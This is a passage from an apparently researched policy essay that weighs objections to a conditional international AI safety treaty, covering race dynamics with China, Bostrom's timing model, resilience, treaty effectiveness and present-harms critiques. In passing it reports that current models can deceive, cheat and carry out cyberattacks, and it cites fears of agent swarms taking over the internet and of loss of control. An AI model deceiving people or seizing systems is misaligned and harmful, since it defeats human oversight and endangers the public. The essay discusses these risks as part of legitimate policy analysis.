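| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cutting corners | Helps |
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners | Harms, by delaying benefits |

The middle range grows when there are more than two developers. If the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and most developers are careful even without a rule. Strict monitoring can then do harm where the risk is low, because it discourages quick innovation that would have benefited everyone.

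Opponents of a treaty can fairly cite this as a case where safety rules make people worse off. But the model includes only the developers' gains and losses, so even a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking. Han and colleagues checked that the boundaries stay the same when competitors share the setback, but the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. If a disaster also did harm to outsiders equal to ten times the value of the prize, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 3%. For loss of control, the range of risk in which regulation does harm could be very small.

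The model supports making a treaty conditional, since the right policy changes as the risk rises. States would leave developers alone below the lower boundary and enforce safety above it. But they would have to know roughly where that boundary is.

### Whether China would gain

The most common form of the race objection in Washington is that a treaty would help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why Beijing would want one. First, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They compare the cheating they expect from China to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and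 the Soviet Union's violations of later arms agreements. They propose instead that the United States cut off China's access to chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

Both reasons depend on China cheating. If the two countries stopped at the same time, the United States would keep its current lead. China might even lose more, since a follower that learns from American models would have no new ones to learn from.

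The objection is stronger against a conditional treaty than against a simultaneous halt. Since the Conditional AI Safety Treaty pauses only the model that testers find dangerous, Chinese developers could lawfully catch up with an American company that had to stop first. Advocates may think this is a reasonable sacrifice for safety, but an American senator might disagree.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that, in his September essay, Amodei limits any slowdown by democracies to the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. A six-month lead would then allow six months of delay in total, far less than many advocates of a pause want.

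Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the case for racing relies too heavily on the vague idea of a "lead". One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and a small advantage on a test does not make a country militarily dominant. Racing is also dangerous, because Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort if they thought American companies were about to build human-level AI.

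Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's essay is some evidence against the "gift to China" argument, which Leavy (2026) put in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry joined the criticism within two days. But the response is weak evidence about a treaty, because the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. China's leaders could dislike those demands and still welcome a slower American industry.

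Advocates reply that critics often attack a plan nobody has proposed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes PauseAI, the most extreme campaign group it discusses, as asking mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. The post estimates that the more modest safety rules now being discussed would affect the race by only 1% or 2%, compared with an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power.

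Self-interest might also lead both countries to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium. Racing increases a country's chance of winning, but by less when the technology is less predictable. The paper's formula can be applied to two equal countries, using its safety level of 0.85 for a country that races. If uncertainty is low (0.05 on the paper's scale), racing against a rival that has stopped raises the chance of winning from 50% to 95%. If uncertainty is ten times higher, the chance rises only to 57%, a small gain for the safety given up. A treaty will be less attractive to a government that is confident it knows how to reach superintelligence than to a government that is unsure.

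### What an early signature changes

The simplest reply to all these objections is that the race is already under way, so a treaty would not start it. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two firms. In the model, each firm deploys too early even if it accounts for its own losses from a global disaster, because it ignores the equal loss to its rival. Under some conditions, both firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money.

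This reply shifts the comparison but does not settle it. A treaty could still make an existing race worse by giving it a deadline.

Advocates also argue that states can prevent an overhang by limiting chips. On the assumptions used earlier, a cap on hardware would cut the jump after two years from 576-fold to 36-fold, which helps but is not enough alone. The MIRI agreement would also slow research. It would keep new chips in monitored facilities, but it would not necessarily stop factories from making them. The stock of chips could therefore keep growing, and the safety of a restart would depend on who controlled those facilities.

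One claim is that an agreement made before the trigger is reached removes the reason to rush. If states sign while every model is well below the danger level, no developer has a nearly finished project to rush through, and audits are already in place when a model approaches that level. Whether this claim holds depends on what the pause covers.

If a pause applies only to the model that testers find dangerous, the claim is mostly right. The first developer to reach the trigger has to stop while its rivals continue, so developers have a reason to stay just below the trigger rather than race to it, which is much less worrying. This design also lets China catch up lawfully.

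If a pause stops everyone, as in Barten's original essay, the claim fails. Suppose the best model on the market earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month, and a rival normally overtakes it after three months. Being ahead is then worth $3 billion. If a two-year pause begins while the developer is ahead, and existing models stay on sale, its lead is worth $24 billion. With a 10% chance of such a pause, the expected value of being ahead is

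(0.9 × $3 billion) + (0.1 × $24 billion) = $5.1 billion

At a 50% chance, it is $13.5 billion. States therefore have little incentive to sprint when they sign, but the incentive grows as the trigger approaches, which is when a sprint would be most dangerous.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides a better argument for signing early. It models two profit-seeking firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as research advances. In the pattern of behaviour it studies, a firm that is behind always races, while a firm that is ahead races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other both pause unless they are too far above the threshold, in which case both race. If real companies behave this way, restraint is easier to arrange before their models are far more capable than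 researchers know how to make safe.

Drafters can also remove the reward for rushing to finish a model before a pause. American bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover many payments that a failing company made to its creditors in the 90 days before it filed, so creditors gain less by rushing to collect. An AI treaty could include a similar look-back period. Developers would have to withdraw any frontier model they had finished in the six months before a pause until an institute approved it. To discourage a rush before the treaty is signed, states could start the look-back period on the day talks opened. The rule would not work for open-weight models released during the look-back period.

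## Costs of delay and the resilience alternative

Even if nobody raced or cheated, a pause would delay whatever the next models could do. Accelerationists think this delay would kill people. In the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The debate over delay resumed in September 2026, when Amodei proposed pacing and, sixteen days later, Kumar (2026) published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* in *Time*.

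About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, and a one-year pause delayed it by a full year, 31 million more people would die. A fair account would also include the chance that the same AI kills people. Andreessen gives that chance no weight, and his manifesto lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

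People who fear AI can accept the rest of the argument. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors found a cure for it.

### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make loss of control a serious subject, has made the most careful version of this argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing advanced AI to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die of the disease without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

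The simplest version of his model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises average life expectancy when

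(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

Governments could also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk, though some people would die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

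*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. It follows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), however high it was at the start. The table gives that level, followed by Bostrom's waiting times for four starting risks. A yearly cut of 10% means a tenth of the remaining risk, so 20% becomes 18% after a year.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
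|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is hopeless, waiting achieves nothing. The launch risks in the second column are more alarming than the waiting times. If research cut the risk by 10% a year, the optimal launch in the model would carry a 19% chance of killing everyone.

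Some results also depend heavily on value judgements. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, the table shows a best wait of zero. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the extra centuries lose most of their value. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years.

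In another version of the model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built the dangerous system, when they can study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10% after 1.3 years, but five more years would only bring it to about 8%, so the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would otherwise take five years to build but developers could somehow build it immediately, the best course in the model is to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

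Bostrom's advice to hurry at first contradicts the treaty advocates, but the late pause resembles what they propose. When he adds safety tests to the model, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than launching on any date fixed in advance. He notes that this works only if decision-makers act on the results. A conditional treaty would commit them to doing so.

### Whose lives the model counts

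Bostrom's model counts only people who are alive now, so it gives no weight to the loss of future generations. He chose this "person-affecting" view deliberately. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if one also counts future people and the delay makes extinction less likely.

In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably gone extinct. The reader also thought that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that he does not hold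 the person-affecting view as his overall position, but thinks it could be one part of a sound one. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but deaths are concentrated in old age. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, so the model has roughly three times as many people dying in the first year of a delay as actually would. With a death rate of 0.8% and risk falling by 10% a year, it would be best to launch when the risk reaches about 6%, instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would be around ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

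The size of the medical gain matters about as much. If superintelligence added 20 years of life instead of 1,360, and the death rate stayed at Bostrom's 2.5%, the optimal delay for an initial risk of 20% would be almost 11 years.

The effects of delay also depend on how long people have left to live. If risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left would do best to accept a launch at a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include many old and sick people, favours an earlier launch. But a failed launch would also kill young people, who could have waited longer.

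The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. The analysis does lend respectable support to the idea that delay harms people, which treaty advocates have to answer.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, including a compute overhang and growing state control. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less scrutiny. The main risk he associates with a strictly enforced international ban is that it becomes permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. The officials in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill,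 so they and their successors will have good personal reasons to wait.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty faces this danger because it has no separate rule for ending a pause. A fixed term that could be extended only by a new decision would help. Bostrom is more favourable to a pause of this kind, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a limited period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

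### What a year or two would buy

Treaty advocates answer the accelerationists that a conditional treaty delays nothing until someone finds danger. A 10% chance of a one-year pause amounts to an expected delay of about five weeks. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay causes 31 million deaths, that is 3.1 million expected deaths. The treaty would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. This comparison counts every death equally, though a young person loses more years than an old one. Nobody knows whether a treaty would lower the risk by even that much.

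The actual harm from a pause would probably be smaller. Doctors could keep using existing models, and Barten's proposal exempts systems built only for drug discovery. Bostrom himself expects AI that falls just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach patients. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society adopts new technology slowly. If they are right, pausing the training of new models would delay the benefits by less than the length of the pause. Accelerationists can still reply that delaying a system that could speed up medical research also delays everything that follows from it.

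Pacing would slow AI progress less than a pause would. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean W. Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, as saying that the slowdown he wants is temporary and would leave AI progressing much faster than it does now. The loss would then be the difference between that speed and an even faster one.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what researchers would do with the time. Amodei would use it for alignment research on current models. These models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use them to test ways of preventing such behaviour. He believes even an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public time to debate how people should use the technology.

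Lifland thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but hardly argues for it.

In Bostrom's model, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces risk. A two-year pause lowers a 20% risk to 5% if research halves the risk each year, but only to about 16% if research cuts it by a tenth each year. Nobody has measured the rate, and it might differ between a pause and ordinary development. A treaty could improve the chance of faster progress by requiring developers to use a set share of their computing power for safety research during a pause.

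Some people want AI to arrive quickly and favour pacing for that reason. Rao (2026) subtitles *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about haste. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of how haste can cause delay. Boeing developed the aircraft under pressure from a new Airbus model, and American regulators grounded it for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to a longer and cruder halt than any treaty would impose. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, because the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

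None of this helps if the danger is an accident nobody recovers from. But it weakens the claim that every month of delay is a month lost, because a developer who avoids a disaster may reach the same cures sooner.

### One barrier or many

Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the effort on resilience instead, which they make the main approach to catastrophic risks in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose main harms, such as inequality, would resemble those of earlier technologies.

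Their reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a dangerous ability. They estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of an AI ability by a few months at most. A single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could then cause instability, because many more people could build models with the restricted ability. A society that had relied on the rules would suffer more than one that had built resilience.

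Several defences can be safer than one because the others still work when one fails. If an attacker has to get past four independent defences and each stops half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 succeeds. If one of the defences fails completely, one in eight succeeds. A single barrier that stops 15 attempts out of 16 is just as good until it fails, after which every attempt succeeds. The advantage is usually smaller in practice because real defences are rarely independent, and one clever technique may defeat several.

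In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan adds that people learn from small failures. If weak models spread first, defenders can improve their methods as the models get stronger, much as a body builds immunity. They would get no such practice if a barrier held until a very strong model got out.

Cybersecurity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for resilience. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. Programs that search for vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than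 attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems.

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the following:

- **Cybersecurity:** experts should use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems that cannot do it themselves. Rewards for reporting faults should cover more than technology companies' products.
- **Biosecurity:** firms that make synthetic DNA should screen their orders better, and governments should track access to dangerous materials. Researchers should use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. Trusted experts should try to make dangerous substances with AI's help in order to find gaps in these controls.

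The biological measures work because a recipe is only one step in an attack. The attacker still has to buy materials, get hold of equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to write down. Better screening also helps against an attacker who never used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. They call the policy record underwhelming and say that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures hamper American policymaking. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local bodies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions are also more morally satisfying, because they place the burden on those who create the risk.

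This admission weakens their argument. They fear that governments relying on nonproliferation would neglect other defences, but governments have neglected those defences even without an AI treaty. Rejecting one might not make them act. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that resilience would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate what either would cost.

Their figure of a few months also reflects developers' current freedom to publish models close to the frontier. A treaty that bound both American and Chinese developers could delay the spread of an ability for longer, at least until unmonitored people could afford it. If that took two or three years, a hospital could replace many of its vulnerable systems in the meantime, so limits and resilience can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor's qualified support for testing before release rests on the same idea.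 A treaty could go further and require members to fund defences during a pause.

Resilience is much less useful against loss of control. It can limit what a moderately capable system does. A swarm of agents that tried to take over the internet, as Amodei fears, would do less damage if more computers had up-to-date software. But recovery requires people who are still alive and in charge of their institutions. A system better than human experts at finding weaknesses might also defeat several layers of defence at once.

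*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its case for restraint on the assumption that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower all of humanity unless people restrain its development to give alignment research more time. The essay asks critics who find this too unlikely what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. The question is useful for defenders of resilience because many of their arguments concern criminals and terrorists who misuse a model that otherwise does what people tell it.

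States can act before settling the matter. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States take "low-regret" steps now. These steps would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated, but would prepare the country for pacing if it becomes necessary. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures would qualify as low-regret. A treaty's audits might too, if small developers did not have to bear their cost.

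### The record of treaties

A critic who accepts both the danger and the need for limits may still doubt that a treaty would deliver them. The best-known evidence for this doubt is a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health, law and political science at York University in Canada, and his colleagues. Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team spent ten years on the review, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved. Hoffman says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically.

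The studies measured different things, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The team then compared six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* explains that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties in the other five fields had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained prestige by signing and faced few consequences for ignoring it. One of the largest reductions in child labour came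 with a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already included this comparison, so the team did not pick it after seeing the results. But the plan defined enforcement more loosely, counting public "naming and shaming".

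These findings are less damning than the title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman note that some of the treaties may simply lack rigorous studies. A Z-statistic also reflects both the size of an effect and the precision of its measurement, so a small effect in a large study can score as high as a large effect in a small one. It is particularly hard to measure whether a treaty prevented something rare, such as a nuclear war. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out bilateral arms control agreements such as SALT I and would leave out an agreement between the United States and China alone.

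Even so, the review is a serious warning to the drafters of a conditional AI treaty. Much of what the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require from the first day is oversight and transparency. These are necessary to detect the trigger, but Hoffman's results give no reason to expect them to make a government order a pause. For that, the treaty would need penalties that a government feared more than losing its best model.

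Trade agreements may work partly because members can retaliate by withdrawing benefits they have granted. An AI treaty could use access to advanced chips in a similar way, guaranteeing it to members and cutting off any state that refused a required pause. The threat of losing access would be weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, than against countries that import them.

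Studies in the review found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after coming into force. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work more by changing attitudes during negotiations than by creating legal duties. In that case, talks about AI could be valuable even if the text were weak. But the main duty of a conditional treaty may not apply for years, so the treaty would have to constrain governments long after signing, perhaps under leaders who had no part in signing it. Regular exercises in which the institutes and governments rehearsed a pause might help maintain the commitment.

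Poirier and Hoffman also report signs that treaties negotiated by many countries have less effect, possibly because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This favours starting with the few countries that build frontier models or make advanced chips, although dividing states into two classes creates resentment.

Governments have also become less willing to agree to strict weapons treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies disarmament at Uppsala University, counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. This is better evidence about relations between the great powers than about whether such treaties work, but an AI treaty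 would depend on the same relations.

Signing a treaty may not be enough either. A separate study at the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined the gap between signing and ratifying in 128 arms control agreements, with AI governance in mind. Thirty-three states have signed the Arms Trade Treaty but not ratified it. A state that had signed but not ratified an AI treaty would normally have no binding duty to order a pause when testers found a dangerous model. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the need for US Senate approval by making it a political agreement, and three years later a new US president withdrew from it.

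States can shorten the gap by applying a treaty provisionally before they have all ratified it. They applied the GATT this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and it had some of the largest effects in Hoffman's review. An AI treaty's audits could also start provisionally, and so could the duty to pause in countries whose laws allow it.

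## Attention to present harms

Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners would need years to get a conditional treaty signed, ratified and enforced. Some scholars of AI ethics think that time should go to reducing the harm AI is already doing. They argue that a treaty against a future catastrophe takes attention, money and legal effort away from people who are suffering now. They also argue that it lets AI companies present themselves as protecting the public from a danger the companies themselves are creating.

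### From the pause letter to the 2026 slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Within days its four listed authors, Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter. They wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it.

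PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes four critics of the letter on the present harms of AI. They said that companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few firms, that synthetic media reproduces oppression and makes reliable information harder to find, and that the concentration of power in a few hands worsens social inequality. They agreed with some of the letter's measures but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, an early version of the complaint about vague triggers.

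The four did not want the race to continue either. They called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which people could make differently.

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres added a historical argument to the objection. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On their account, the people building AGI keep many of the eugenicists' prejudices and talk about "safety" to avoid accountability. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything.

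Even if the history is right, it is weak evidence about the danger. Someone can fear that a model will kill people now alive without holding any view about trillions of future digital people. In the paper, Gebru and Torres advise researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Their advice is stricter in one respect than Barten's proposal, because they do not want anyone to attempt AGI.

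Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna brought the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, Wink (2026) summarises their argument that people who expect abundance and people who expect catastrophe both overestimate the technology, and that the public should deal with the threats already here.

Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 brought the same reply. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war. In Goodman's (2026) interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru said that company heads market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Staff at the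 AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made similar arguments. According to the institute's *Press* page, its senior director, Kate Brennan, steered a *New York Times* discussion in October away from abstract risk and towards harms that companies are causing. In November its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, contrasted "unsubstantiated extinction claims" with established methods of risk assessment.

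### Fiction, scarce attention and the choice of priorities

These critics claim that the future harm is fictional, that attention is limited, and that the wrong people are choosing the priorities. Each claim needs different evidence and could be true without the others. For example, a legislator could think extinction quite possible and still find that a treaty crowds out a law on facial recognition.

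The claim that the harm is fictional goes further than doubts about speculative risk, and the break-ins of 2026 have made that claim harder to defend. Gebru describes the systems as faulty, but a faulty agent with internet access can still do a lot of damage. AI Now's staff blame the companies for neglecting standard security measures, which is a reason to inspect them.

The claim about attention is the one that researchers have tested most directly.

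### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. The samples came from Prolific, a paid survey panel, and were balanced by gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice.

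Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

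The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for this. A value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
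| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. The others rose slightly, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

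The exception deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third study did not reproduce this drop. Its P value implies that the true effect there probably lies between −0.18 and +0.40, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely but a small one remains possible.

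*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, calls the distraction claim simply untrue, which is too strong. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The comparison with the control group also leaves out the competition for attention that critics worry about. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about a biased welfare system. Comparing participants who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms would come closer to that situation.

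The result fits other evidence that extinction risk attracts less public attention than other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, treaty campaigners need to draw on present harms to win public support.

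### Hearings, staff and budgets

A treaty could displace laws on present harms by taking up legislative time, even if voters care about those harms as much as before. Suppose a parliament has time to pass two AI laws in a session, and three bills on present harms are waiting. If ratifying a treaty takes one of the two places, only one of those bills can pass. If alarm about AI persuades the parliament to make time for a third law, two of the bills can still pass, as they could have without the treaty.

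Funding work on a treaty doesn't harm a regulator that handles discrimination unless the finance ministry takes the money from that regulator's budget. Expert staff are harder to add, because few government lawyers understand AI and training more takes years.

There is some evidence that institutions do choose among AI risks. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it focused the institute on serious security risks and left bias out of its work. This resembles the displacement that critics describe, though ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security, not extinction. In the United States, AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, called the Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a stalling tactic that turned the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They objected to the delay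 and the companies' influence more than to the subject of the talks.

Present harms are still on the agenda, however. In June 2026, witnesses from the AI Now Institute testified before the Senate Banking Committee and a House subcommittee on protecting workers. Holding a hearing takes much less effort than passing a law, so this is modest evidence. A proper test would compare bills, committee hours and budgets before and after a burst of news about extinction risk, which an experiment with headlines cannot do.

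### Companies as guardians

In May 2023 Sam Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* points out that Altman had recently suggested OpenAI might leave Europe over the EU's planned AI rules, which dealt with copyright, privacy and police use. Sarah Myers West complained more generally that year, in AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future".

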